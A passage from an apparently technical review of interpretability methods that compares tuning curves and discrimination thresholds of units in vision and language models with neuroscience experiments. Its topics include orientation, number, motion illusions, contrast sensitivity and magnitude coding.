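where b is the floor, A the height above it, θ_pref the preferred orientation and κ the sharpness. The half-width is how far one has to turn from the preferred orientation before the response above the floor drops by half:

half-width = ½·arccos(1 − ln 2/κ).

With κ = 2, it is about 25 degrees.

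Indices like these can hide how large an effect is. Responses of 109, 104, 101 and 104 also give an OSI of 0.57, because the subtraction removes the common 100, yet orientation changes the response by only about 8%. Another common index has a different weakness, which Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found in flyvis, an artificial network wired like the motion-vision system of a fruit fly. The index compares a cell's responses to motion in its preferred direction and in the opposite one:

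DSI = (R_pref − R_opp)/(|R_pref| + |R_opp|).

The indices for face cells and depth units have much the same form, but an artificial unit's response can be negative, unlike a real cell's firing rate. If R_pref is positive and R_opp is zero or negative, the index is exactly 1, whether the two responses are 5 and −1 or 0.02 and −0.01. The index equalled 1 for 140 of the 400 cases Dhawan measured. Reporting the difference in activation next to the index shows how far apart the two responses are.

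### Orientation in vision transformers

Mohan and colleagues measured orientation tuning with gratings, patches of regular stripes that fade out towards the edges. They used 36 orientations, five degrees apart, at five spatial frequencies from coarse to fine stripes. They showed each combination in four phases (sideways shifts of the stripes), making 720 images per model. They recorded activations at nine depths in each model and analysed three kinds of unit: single entries in a layer's activations, neurons inside a layer's feed-forward part, and SAE features. Their main results use SAEs with 2,048 features, trained on 256 photographs. They rotated the photographs at random because ordinary photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than edges at other angles.

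For each feature, they combined the responses to the four phases by taking their root mean square, so that swapping the black and white stripes would have little effect. This gave one curve for each of five spatial frequencies, and they kept the one with the highest OSI. Choosing the best of five curves makes a high score by chance more likely. If each curve had a 5% chance of reaching some score and the five were independent, at least one would reach it 23% of the time.

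To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the orientation labels on all five curves, recomputed the five scores and kept the highest. They repeated the shuffle many times to see how high the score at the best frequency gets by chance. A feature counted as selective if fewer than about 5% of the shuffled scores matched or exceeded its own.

A feature can pass this test even if its response depends only slightly on orientation, especially in a network without noise. Gratings five degrees apart look alike, so most features will respond to them similarly and have smooth curves. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so a slight but orderly dependence can score higher than nearly all the shuffles. An untrained network is a useful second control, and the researchers used one when they followed the neurons of a large CLIP model through its training. After training, the early and middle layers had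 more orientation-selective neurons than in the untrained network, while the deep layers had lost selectivity.

Across the models, the typical half-width was between 15 and 40 degrees, which the study treats as the range for cells in V1. The models differed more in where they encoded orientation. The study scored each layer by how closely the differences between its activations followed the differences in orientation. In most models, this score rose in the early layers and fell later.

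- In DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn by matching the outputs of two copies of the network, it stayed high until about 60% of the way through.
- In AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next part of its input, it had collapsed by 10%.
- In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising in the last layer.

The share of selective SAE features also fell earliest in AIMv2, and MAE kept the largest share in its deep layers. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned. Model size made little difference between layers at the same relative depth, except in AIMv2, whose larger versions have wider layers instead of more layers.

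Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method has the strongest effect. But the models also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the method. As a check, they compared three models that all learned by matching images to text, two of which differed only in their data. This helps separate the effect of data for that one method, but leaves open how much data contributed to the differences between the other methods.

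A linear regression on the activations explained more than 95% of the variance in orientation at every layer of every model, including layers whose activations were no longer organised mainly by orientation. The researchers would have missed the differences between the models if they had used only the regression.

The study acknowledges that gratings do not capture how the models process orientation in natural images. A grating has one orientation, but a photograph of a street has many, and the response to one edge may depend on what surrounds it. A feature whose response peaks sharply at 45 degrees could encode edges at that angle, slanted fur, or part of a curve. The researchers also averaged each response over all the patches of the image, which discards its location. Before applying the label "45-degree edge" to photographs, one could measure the main orientation in many patches of natural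 images and check whether the response curve from gratings predicts the feature's activations there.

### Curve detectors

Interpretability researchers used tuning curves to tell curves from straight edges several years earlier. *Curve Detectors* (2020) examined neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The images that activated these neurons most strongly contained curves, but natural curves come with particular objects, colours and textures, so the researchers drew artificial curves and varied their orientation. They considered these drawings their most compelling evidence that the neurons ignored certain irrelevant properties. They also argued that the neurons had no meaningful second function and that together they covered every orientation of curve.

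The neurons responded weakly to straight edges and angles. The article explains this as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. Because of this weak response, a curve neuron might show orientation tuning in an experiment that used only straight gratings. Varying the curvature as well would distinguish a curve detector from an orientation detector.

A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), worked out how the network detects curves from its weights, then used the same ideas to build curve neurons by hand. The hand-built neurons responded similarly to the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This goes further than measuring a tuning curve, because it tests an explanation of how the network produces those responses. Similar responses to drawn curves don't show that the two sets of neurons would respond similarly to photographs.

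*High-Low Frequency Detectors* applied the method to neurons that respond when fine detail on one side of a region meets a smooth area on the other. The neurons fire at this change in detail even where there is no object boundary, so "object boundary" would be the wrong label for them. The two often occur together because a camera usually blurs the background behind an object.

Comparing tuning curves across neurons can also show that a feature is missing, which a label for a single neuron cannot. InceptionV1's curve neurons had gaps between their preferred orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the experiment on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the same kind of drawings and found features that responded most strongly to orientations in those gaps.

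### Units that seem to count

Number is harder to isolate than orientation. For N dots of equal area a, the total area is A = N·a, and so

log A = log N + log a.

No set of images can make the number of dots independent of both dot size and total dot area, because total area has to increase with number if dot size is unrelated to number, and the dots have to shrink as their number grows if total area is constant. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* gives a correlation of −0.89 between dot area and the logarithm of number in one set with constant total area. Number also can't be independent of both density and the area over which the dots are spread, because it is the product of the two.

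The usual solution is to measure the tuning curve on several sets with different controls. One set might hold total area constant and another dot size. A feature for either property should have a flat curve in the set that holds it constant, while a number feature should have the same curve in both sets. Two sets may still not be enough, because a feature for the total length of edges would rise in both. Going from 1 to 16 round dots multiplies their total perimeter by 16 if dot size is constant, and by 4 if total area is constant.

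In 2019, Nasr and colleagues looked for number-selective units in a network trained to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020) report in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that the test used 16 numbers between 1 and 30 and three sets of images. The first set had dots of random size and spacing, the second had dots with constant total area and density, and the third had various shapes spread over a constant area. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a statistically significant effect on its activation, and the image set had no significant effect and did not significantly change the effect of number. With seven images for each combination of number and set, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met these criteria. Their average tuning curves had peaks like those of number cells in monkeys. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* applied the same criteria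 to images of zero to four dots and found units that responded most to an empty display.

Zhang and Wu repeated the 2019 test with more images. The share of selective units dropped to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. In an untrained network with random weights, 12.8% of units passed the original test. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units were an artefact of using too few images.

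The result from the untrained network is strong evidence against the idea that learning to recognise objects produces these units. The drop to zero is weaker evidence that no unit tracks number. To pass the rule, a unit must show no significant effect of the image set, and with enough images almost any real effect becomes significant. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two sets by 0.15 standard deviations. This difference is 1.1 standard errors with seven images per combination and 3.8 with 80, and the cutoff is about 2.6. The same unit would therefore pass with seven images and fail with 80, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The rule also doesn't require a large effect of number. Reporting the sizes of both effects would be more informative than counting the units that pass.

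Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But when they made dot sizes 50% more variable than in training, the network's accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2%.

Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested whether dot patterns were too unlike the training images. They used 16,000 rendered test images of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. Only 0.39% of units met the rule in a network trained to recognise objects, and 0.05% in a network trained on number. Yet the second network was much better at classifying number, even with objects it had not seen. Information about number may be spread over many units, none of which meets the rule. Truong (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional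 Neural Networks*, removed the less relevant units and found a compatible result: number units were not critical to how the remaining population represented number.

Researchers still disagree about how much networks respond to number and how much to area. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* found that number was the main influence on choices by both people and networks trained without labels, but that total perimeter also had an effect. More recently, *Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks* found that a linear readout recovered total area better than number from untrained networks and from networks trained to classify photographs. Training on counting reversed this after one pass through the training images. The main direction of variation then shared 95% of its variance with number and none with area.

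*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the share of number-selective units in a network reveals little. In AlexNet, this share fell from 7.7% before training to 5.7% after training on photographs. Training sharpened the units' tuning, raising the average selectivity index from 0.57 to 0.95, but hardly changed how accurately a linear readout could tell which of two dot patterns had more dots (84.5% before and 85.4% after).

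The trained and untrained networks differed more clearly when the count of white dots conflicted with their proportion. The researchers showed the networks patterns of black and white dots and trained a readout to choose the pattern with the higher proportion of white dots. When that pattern contained fewer white dots, the readout was right 49.9% of the time for the untrained network and 60.6% for the trained one. The trained network's readout was right 78.9% of the time when count and proportion agreed, so count still had a large influence.

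The conflict score alone would have been misleading. A network trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% when the cues conflicted but only 52.3% when they agreed, so it was worse overall. Cho and colleagues also altered the activations of trained networks to make the directions for number and proportion closer to perpendicular. Removing one quantity then did less damage to the readout of the other. The accuracy of the readouts barely changed, so a readout can be accurate without being independent of a correlated quantity.

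For networks trained only on objects, these results support the claim that many units are sensitive to the number of dots. But dot size, area and perimeter can also affect a unit's response, so the results do not support "number" as a general label for that response.

### Changing a number in a prompt

In text, an experimenter can change a number and leave every other word alone. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also compared neurons' tuning curves across different ways of writing the numbers, because the neurons might have responded to particular digits. In three model families, the correlation between curves averaged 0.59 to 0.70 for neurons with bell-shaped tuning and 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The tuning therefore partly carries over between formats, though some agreement would occur anyway, as it does for random neurons.

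A number can also change how serious a situation is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used such numbers to test directions for emotions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, because properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the results.

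The researchers then gave the model the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", varying X from safe to dangerous doses, and recorded the emotion features at the last token before the model's reply. According to a summary by Anthropic, the "afraid" feature became more active and the "calm" feature less active as the dose approached life-threatening levels. Plotting feature activity against dose gives something close to what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve.

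The words "afraid" and "calm" never appear in the prompt, and only the number changes, so the features cannot be responding only to emotional vocabulary. A feature for large numbers would also produce a rising curve, but it should rise throughout the range, whereas a response to danger should stay fairly flat over ordinary doses and rise near the safe limit. Another control is a sentence in which a larger number is reassuring, such as how many months someone's savings will last. The "afraid" curve should then fall as the number increases. The researchers varied quantities in several templates and concluded that the features follow the meaning of the prompt rather than numerical patterns.

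Varying the dose doesn't rule out some alternative labels. It changes the danger, but someone who takes too much without knowing the limit may not be afraid. It also changes the reply, since a dangerous dose calls for an urgent warning, and the researchers describe these features as reflecting emotions relevant to the text that comes next. A feature that encoded danger or the urgency of the reply would therefore produce a similar curve. To separate danger from fear, one could keep the dose at a dangerous level and vary how worried the person is.

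If a model encodes numbers roughly logarithmically, as in Cacioli's experiments, doubling the dose at each step covers the range more evenly than adding 500 mg.

### A visual illusion that is partly ordinary motion

Even a controlled stimulus can have a correlate that its designer overlooked. In an illusion called reverse-phi, a pattern moves in small steps and its contrast inverts at each step, swapping black and white. People and flies see it move backwards. Experiments on flies link the effect to interactions between the pathways for bright and dark motion. An artificial network's output might also indicate backward motion because of an overlooked correlate in the stimulus, even if the network doesn't contain the same mechanism.

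Dhawan tested this in flyvis, which comes as a set of 50 separately trained models, and found a problem with the simplest version of the stimulus. It consists of black and white stripes of equal width. Inverting them gives exactly the same picture as moving them sideways by half a period, where a period is the width of one black and one white stripe together. If λ is the period and s the size of each step, a step with inversion is the same as an ordinary movement of

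s − λ/2.

With steps of a quarter period, this is −λ/4, which is ordinary backward motion at the same speed. In this test, the outputs of 49 of the 50 models indicated backward motion, but any working motion detector would give the same result.

Dhawan then used a version from the fly experiments, in which every second stripe stays grey and the others switch between black and white. None of its 836 inverted frames was a shifted copy of the corresponding uninverted frame. But each frame could still be split into the old black-and-white pattern at half contrast and a uniform flicker of the whole picture, so the backward motion was still present.

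The table shows how many networks reversed direction with the new stimulus. The comparison group is 15 ordinary convolutional networks of three sizes, which Dhawan trained on the same motion task. Periods are in degrees of the fly's visual field, and speeds are in degrees per second.

| Networks | Period | 197 | 99 | 66 | 39 | 20 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flyvis, out of 50 | 30° | 14 | 46 | 25 | 32 | 37 | 20 |
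| flyvis, out of 50 | 90° | 3 | 32 | 37 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolutional, out of 15 | 30° | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Convolutional, out of 15 | 90° | 0 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

An experiment that used only 30-degree stripes moving at 99 degrees per second would have found the illusion in 46 of 50 models. An experiment at twice that speed would have found it in 14. At the next speed below 99 degrees per second, the count fell to 25, although nearly all the models were still correct on ordinary motion. Dhawan could not explain this drop. At the slowest speeds, many models failed on ordinary motion too, so those results are hard to interpret.

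The formula may partly explain why the period matters. Each step was about 4 degrees, so with a 30-degree period, the inverted stripes match a backward shift of about 11 degrees or a forward shift of about 19, and the backward match is much closer. With a 90-degree period, the shifts are about 41 and 49 degrees, and the direction is almost ambiguous.

The convolutional networks have none of the fly's wiring, yet they also reverse at some periods and speeds, so reversal is poor evidence that flyvis uses the fly's mechanism. Tests with a second illusion did not support that claim either. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually and then drops sharply, over and over. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would report motion in the direction the fly turns, and that the direction would flip when the pattern was reversed. Three models reported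 the predicted direction for each version of the pattern, and none did for both.

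## Measuring thresholds

A tuning curve shows a feature's average response at each stimulus value, but not how much individual responses vary. Suppose a "depth" feature has a mean activation of 10 for lamps 2 metres away and 8 for lamps 2.4 metres away. If every activation stays within 0.2 of its mean, the nearer lamp always gives the higher activation, but if activations vary by several units, the farther lamp often will. A threshold depends on both the means and the variation, and in this example it is the smallest difference in distance at which the nearer lamp gives the higher activation with a chosen reliability.

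In *Sense and the Single Neuron*, Parker and Newsome (1998) describe a 1942 study by Hecht and colleagues, whose participants looked for very weak flashes of light in the dark. Over a range of intensities, the same person saw some flashes and missed others that were equally bright. The psychometric function, which here plots the share of flashes detected against their intensity, therefore rose gradually. A common choice of threshold is the intensity at which people detect half of the flashes. The curve is shallower when responses vary more. This variation can come from the eye, the brain or the stimulus itself, since the number of photons in a weak flash is unpredictable.

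### From activations to a threshold

Take two sets of activations with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The measure d′, used earlier for face cells, is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ.

Now imagine a judge who gets one activation from each set and guesses that the higher one belongs to the nearer lamp. If the activations follow bell curves, the judge is right with probability

P = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because both activations vary.

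For the two lamps, let σ be 2. Then d′ is (10 − 8)/2 = 1, and P is Φ(0.71), or about 76%. The judge is right 75% of the time when d′ is 0.95, which means a difference of 1.9 between the means. If the mean activation falls by 5 per metre in this range, the threshold is 1.9/5 = 0.38 metres.

Dividing the threshold by the starting distance gives the Weber fraction, 0.38/2 = 0.19. According to Weber's law, this fraction stays roughly constant as the magnitude grows. A feature that obeyed the law would have a threshold of about 1.1 metres for lamps 6 metres away.

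The calculation does not have to assume bell curves. *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex* describes a simpler method for neurons that respond to movement across the skin. The researchers randomly drew one recorded response to the neuron's preferred direction and one to another direction, repeated this 500 times, and counted how often the preferred direction had the larger response. Using every possible pair would give the AUC. Plotting the result against the difference in direction gives a neurometric function, the single-neuron counterpart of a psychometric function.

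Measuring a threshold works best when the response only rises or only falls over the range tested. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions in a visual stereo-motion task* reports adequate thresholds for only 75 of 93 neurons in one dataset, because the method requires nearly monotonic tuning. A feature whose activation peaks at three metres detects small changes around that distance poorly, because its curve is flat there. Its threshold can be much lower on the slopes of the peak, so the feature measures distance most precisely at a different distance from the one that activates it most.

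### Finding a threshold with few trials

Testing many fixed differences wastes effort, as lab notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain for hearing tests, because trials with an obvious or an undetectable stimulus hardly improve the estimate. A staircase avoids most of these trials by adjusting the difficulty as it goes. In the version that Tan and Pizlo (2005) teach, the difference between two stimuli shrinks after three correct answers in a row and grows after one error. The staircase settles where three correct answers in a row are as likely as not. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

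p³ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.794,

and the threshold is the difference that gives 79.4% correct.

Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992), in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, note that a curve estimated from adaptive tracking may be accurate near the threshold and poor elsewhere. In *Adaptive psychophysical procedures and imbalance in the psychometric function*, Saberi and Green (1996) analyse how the step size and the required number of correct answers affect the average estimate and its spread. Thresholds are therefore easiest to compare if they come from the same adaptive rule.

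Bisection is another way to find a network's threshold. For a range of 0 to 2 metres, the first step measures accuracy at a difference of 1 metre, using 1,000 pairs of images. If accuracy is above 75%, the threshold is below 1 metre, and the next step tests 0.5 metres. Eight halvings narrow the range to less than a centimetre, compared with 200 tests at one-centimetre intervals. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error near the threshold is about 1.4 percentage points, so the last few steps may select the wrong half of the range. Bisection also fails if accuracy dips and rises again. Measuring the whole curve is safer when activations take little compute. Staircases and bisection are most useful when each trial requires a newly rendered scene or a call to a large model.

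### Single neurons and the animal's own judgement

*The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) compared the thresholds of individual neurons with those of the monkeys they were recorded from. Three monkeys watched displays of dots for two seconds at a time. Some percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random. The monkey then reported the direction with an eye movement. During each trial, the researchers recorded from a neuron in the motion area MT. They matched the display's size, position, speed and direction to the neuron's preferences, so that they could measure both thresholds on the same task and the same trials.

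They fitted both sets of results with the function

p = 1 − 0.5·exp[−(c/α)^β],

where p is the probability of a correct choice, c is the percentage of dots moving together, and β sets the steepness. The threshold is α, because at c = α the formula gives 82% correct. To get choices from a neuron, the researchers compared its spike counts for its preferred direction with its counts for the opposite one. The second set of counts stood in for a neuron with the opposite preference.

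In one typical case, the threshold was 4.4% for the neuron and 6.1% for the monkey. Across 216 neurons, the ratio of the neuron's threshold to the monkey's had a geometric mean of 1.19. For 109 neurons, the two curves were statistically indistinguishable. Some neurons had much lower thresholds than the monkey, including one with a threshold of 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%.

These results are evidence that MT neurons play a role in the judgement, because they show that the neurons' signals are precise enough. If every MT neuron had needed ten times as many coherent dots as the monkey, no single neuron could have explained the monkey's choices. Parker and Newsome include this kind of precision among seven criteria for linking neurons to perception. Two others are that a neuron's random fluctuations predict the animal's choices and that interfering with the neuron changes those choices.

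A neuron's precision alone does not show that the animal uses its signal. Britten and colleagues tested 86 of the neurons again while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, and the neurons' thresholds were on average the same as before. Individual neurons' thresholds correlated only weakly (0.29) with the monkey's threshold in the same session, and most of that correlation came from differences between the three animals.

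The match between one neuron's threshold and the monkey's is also puzzling, because the monkey has many such neurons and averaging them should lower its threshold. In simulations by Britten and colleagues, combining just 16 neurons with independent fluctuations cut the threshold to a quarter of the monkey's. The monkey might rely on very few neurons, or it might combine many that fluctuate together and include some insensitive ones. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* notes that later measurements of shared fluctuations raised the estimated number of neurons to between 50 and 100. If so, one neuron's threshold equals the monkey's only because the losses happen to cancel the benefit of combining neurons.

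The comparison also depends on timing and the task. Britten and colleagues counted spikes over the full two seconds, which they justified by showing that monkeys and people improve with longer viewing. But *Estimates of the contribution of single neurons to perception depend on timescale* (2009) concludes that the long viewing time made the neurons look too sensitive relative to the animals. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* reports that, in a different motion task, MT neurons' thresholds averaged 12 times the animal's in one monkey and 16 times in another.

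In *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011) found a clearer limit to the label "perceived motion". They showed small patches one after another along a row, so that the sequence moved in one direction while the pattern inside each patch drifted in the other. The responses of 85 MT neurons followed the drift inside the patches, not the sequence, but people looking at such displays mostly saw the motion of the sequence. The neurons were from monkeys and the viewers were human, but the result shows why matched thresholds in one task do not guarantee that neurons and perception will agree when two kinds of motion conflict.

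### Choosing the source of variation

Most of the variation in these neurons' responses came from the brain. For 56 of the neurons, the researchers ran trials with the same dots each time, and the responses varied as much as before. Repeating an input to an ordinary deterministic network would remove all the variation. With σ at zero, even a tiny difference in activation gives perfect discrimination, and the threshold is zero apart from rounding. To get a meaningful threshold, the experimenter has to introduce variation, and the threshold depends on the kind introduced.

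One choice is noise in the image. If slight pixel noise gives the depth feature a standard deviation of 0.2, its threshold at 2 metres is about 4 centimetres. Another choice is context, such as the background and lighting. If context raises the standard deviation to 2, the threshold for the same feature and tuning curve is 38 centimetres again. The threshold also depends on whether the two lamps in a comparison share a background, because an effect that is equal for both cancels out.

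A language model can supply variation by choosing its answers at random according to their probabilities. Suppose its preference for the correct answer grows in proportion to the difference Δ between two stimuli, as kΔ. The probability of a correct answer is then logistic(kΔ/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Accuracy reaches 75% at

Δ = T·ln 3/k ≈ 1.1·T/k.

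Doubling the sampling temperature doubles the threshold without changing any activation before the answer, so such a threshold depends on the model's answering procedure as much as on its features.

To test a label, the most useful variation is in the correlates. In the earlier equation r = a·n + b·l, n is nearness and l is lowness in the frame. Let lowness vary independently of nearness, with standard deviation s, and suppose nothing else varies. For two objects that differ in nearness by Δn,

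d′ = a·Δn/(b·s),

so the threshold for 75% correct is about

Δn = 0.95·(b/a)·s.

The threshold is zero for a pure distance feature (b = 0), while a pure position feature (a = 0) never reaches threshold, however far apart the objects are. For features between these extremes, the threshold measures the influence of height in units of distance. A tuning curve averaged over the same heights would have slope a for any value of b, so it would not show how strongly height affects the feature.

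Thresholds are also easier to compare than activations, because they are in the units of the stimulus. Suppose a "depth" feature reliably distinguishes distances only when they differ by at least two metres, while the model's answers on the same images are reliable at 20 centimetres. The feature alone can't account for those answers, though it might contribute to them along with other features. Even a feature with a low threshold might encode something that varied with distance in the images, such as apparent size, instead of distance itself.

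### Contrast sensitivity

Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the lowest contrast at which an observer can detect a pattern. In people, it is highest for patterns of medium fineness and falls for coarser and finer ones. In recent measurements of vision models, the results depended heavily on how the experimenter defined detection.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human ...*, gave 45 image encoders a faint pattern and a plain grey field, and measured the angle between the two lists of activations. They added no noise from trial to trial. If this angle worked like human detection, it would be the same at every point on the human threshold curve and would grow with contrast. None of the models they highlighted followed the human curve, although DINOv2 and one image generator's encoder responded most to patterns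 of medium fineness. The models agreed better with humans on detecting one pattern on top of another.

The researchers had to let the models accept fractional pixel values, because rounding to the usual 256 levels often changes an image by more than the contrast a person can detect. Even then, some models gave an angle of zero at most points near the human threshold. An angle above zero doesn't establish a threshold either, because there is no criterion for how large an angle counts as detection. The angle also depends on every activation, including ones the model may not use. Earlier studies trained a classifier to detect the pattern, but Cai and colleagues object that this training biases the result.

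Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided both methods by asking the models. They showed eight open models patterns of filtered noise at 160 contrasts and asked whether the image contained a pattern. The variation came from ten random noise images per condition and 25 wordings of the question. They fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast c with

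P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β]

and took the contrast at 50% as the threshold.

Averaged over wordings, the correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human curve ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version, so the larger version was less like people. No model matched both the shape and height of the human curve. The models' answers also depended on the wording, much more in some models than in others.

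Part of this dependence may have little to do with vision. The questions used the words "a noise", "a design" and "a motif", and a person could reasonably give different answers about the same speckled image. The formula also assumes that the model never says "yes" to a blank image, so a model with a general tendency to say "yes" will seem more sensitive than it is. Showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern would reduce this problem, although a model may still favour one position.

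The thresholds were related to accuracy on ordinary photographs for InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. Removing the pattern sizes to which each model was most sensitive reduced its accuracy the most. The researchers kept the overall change to the pixels equal across pattern sizes, so the strength of the filtering does not explain this.

If a "fur" feature does not activate on a faint picture of fur, its label may be wrong, or the network may be unable to detect the fur at all. Measuring the network's contrast threshold for detecting fur on the same pictures would help distinguish these cases.

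### Numbers, durations and lengths in language models

Cacioli compared three things that a threshold study can easily confuse: how a model's activations are arranged, how well it answers, and whether changing the activations changes the answers. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each value appeared in five sentences, such as one stating that a number is a quantity.

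For each magnitude, Cacioli averaged the activations over the five sentences, then tested whether the distances between these averages followed |n₁ − n₂| or |log n₁ − log n₂|. The logarithmic version fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers. Its rank correlation with the distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For durations, a power law sometimes fitted better still.

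The number results have two simpler possible explanations. One is digit count, since larger numbers have more digits, but this explained only 8% to 15% of the variance in the distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the number. The other is frequency, since small numbers are more common in text. To test this, Cacioli ran the analysis on 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between nouns correlated with differences in meaning at 0.41 to 0.66, but with differences in frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17.

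Logarithmic spacing would produce Weber's law if the variation were the same everywhere. With activations at k·log n and standard deviation σ,

d′ = k·log(n₁/n₂)/σ,

so all pairs with the same ratio are equally easy to tell apart. But the size of the Weber fraction depends on σ, and averaging over sentences removes most of that information. The spacing alone therefore cannot predict whether the fraction will be 0.2 or 0.5.

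Cacioli measured how well the models themselves discriminate quantities by asking them which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represents more. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36), within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy followed the absolute difference between the quantities more closely than their ratio. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, had an estimated fraction of 0.18 but a wider interval, from 0.04 to 1.53.

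The resemblance to people is weak evidence. Llama was right 75.2% of the time at a ratio of 1.05, so applying a 75% criterion to the raw accuracies would give a Weber fraction of about 0.05. The figure of 0.20 depends on the fitting method and on the correction for a preference between answer positions. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the variation came from differences between questions. Some errors probably reflect trouble with phrases like "three dozen" rather than a coarse sense of number.

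Mistral's result is hard to interpret for another reason. The model scored 50% on plain digit comparisons in this experiment because it favoured one answer position, but both models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons in the intervention experiment. The wording of the question may have caused the failure, and the Weber fraction of 0.53 may partly reflect the same problem.

The chance-level scores on durations and lengths mentioned earlier (47% to 50%) may have come from mixing units in the questions. Activations for different durations in the same unit were closer together than activations for equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". A direction labelled "duration" should give those two phrases the same value. Grouping by unit could even produce some of the logarithmic spacing, since seconds, minutes, hours and days cover successive parts of a logarithmic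 scale. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened but did not run that test, so the models may be able to compare durations when they don't have to convert units.

The comparison therefore lacks the main strength of the monkey experiment, which measured the neuron's threshold and the animal's on the same trials. Here, the spacing came from statements about single magnitudes and the accuracy from questions about pairs. These two measures can differ widely. In the version of Llama without assistant training, the numbers had equally clear logarithmic spacing, but the model scored 50% because it could not follow the instruction to compare.

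For the intervention, Cacioli fitted a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number, then pushed the activations along it while the model answered 200 comparison questions. Ten random directions served as controls. The planned test used plain digits and failed, because the models were almost always right and had little room to change. The table shows the results of a later test with expressions like "three dozen". In each model, the later layer has the strongest logarithmic spacing.

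| | Llama, layer 5 | Llama, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in answer probability, percentage points | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect relative to random directions | 4.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |

For Llama's layer 23, the paper's text gives a change of 1.1 points instead of 0.1, but the same ratio to random directions. In both models, the effect changed steadily with the strength of the push at the earlier layer but stayed flat at the later one. Relative to random directions, the layers differ clearly only in Llama, since Mistral's ratio fell much less.

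Even the largest effect is small compared with the baseline accuracy of 78.6%. The direction is also uncertain, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. Cacioli checked that this direction agreed with the main direction of variation among the numbers but did not test alternatives. The later layers may still use magnitude in a form that a shift along one direction does not affect.

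## What a passed test does and does not establish

Suppose the feature labelled "depth" passes every test so far. Its activation depends on distance, hardly changes with height, size, focus or texture, and distinguishes small differences in distance on many backgrounds. This is good evidence that the feature tracks distance. Further argument is needed to show that the model uses the feature to judge distance and that the feature represents distance.

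### Signals that a brain carries but does not use

Showing that a feature tracks a concept means finding what activates it, but showing that the model uses the feature requires intervening on it to see what its activation affects. Recording alone can't establish use in the brain either, because some neurons may only reflect information that later stages don't use (Cicmil and Krug, 2015, *Playing the electric light orchestra*). Neuroscientists can intervene with microstimulation, in which a weak current through an electrode makes nearby cells fire.

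In the motion area MT, neighbouring cells prefer similar directions, so an electrical current applied there strengthens the signal for one direction. If the animal uses that signal to judge direction, its judgements should shift the same way. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, tested this at 102 sites in three monkeys. The monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and a random half of the trials included the current. At one site, the current biased the judgements as much as if an extra 38.7% of the dots had moved in the preferred direction.

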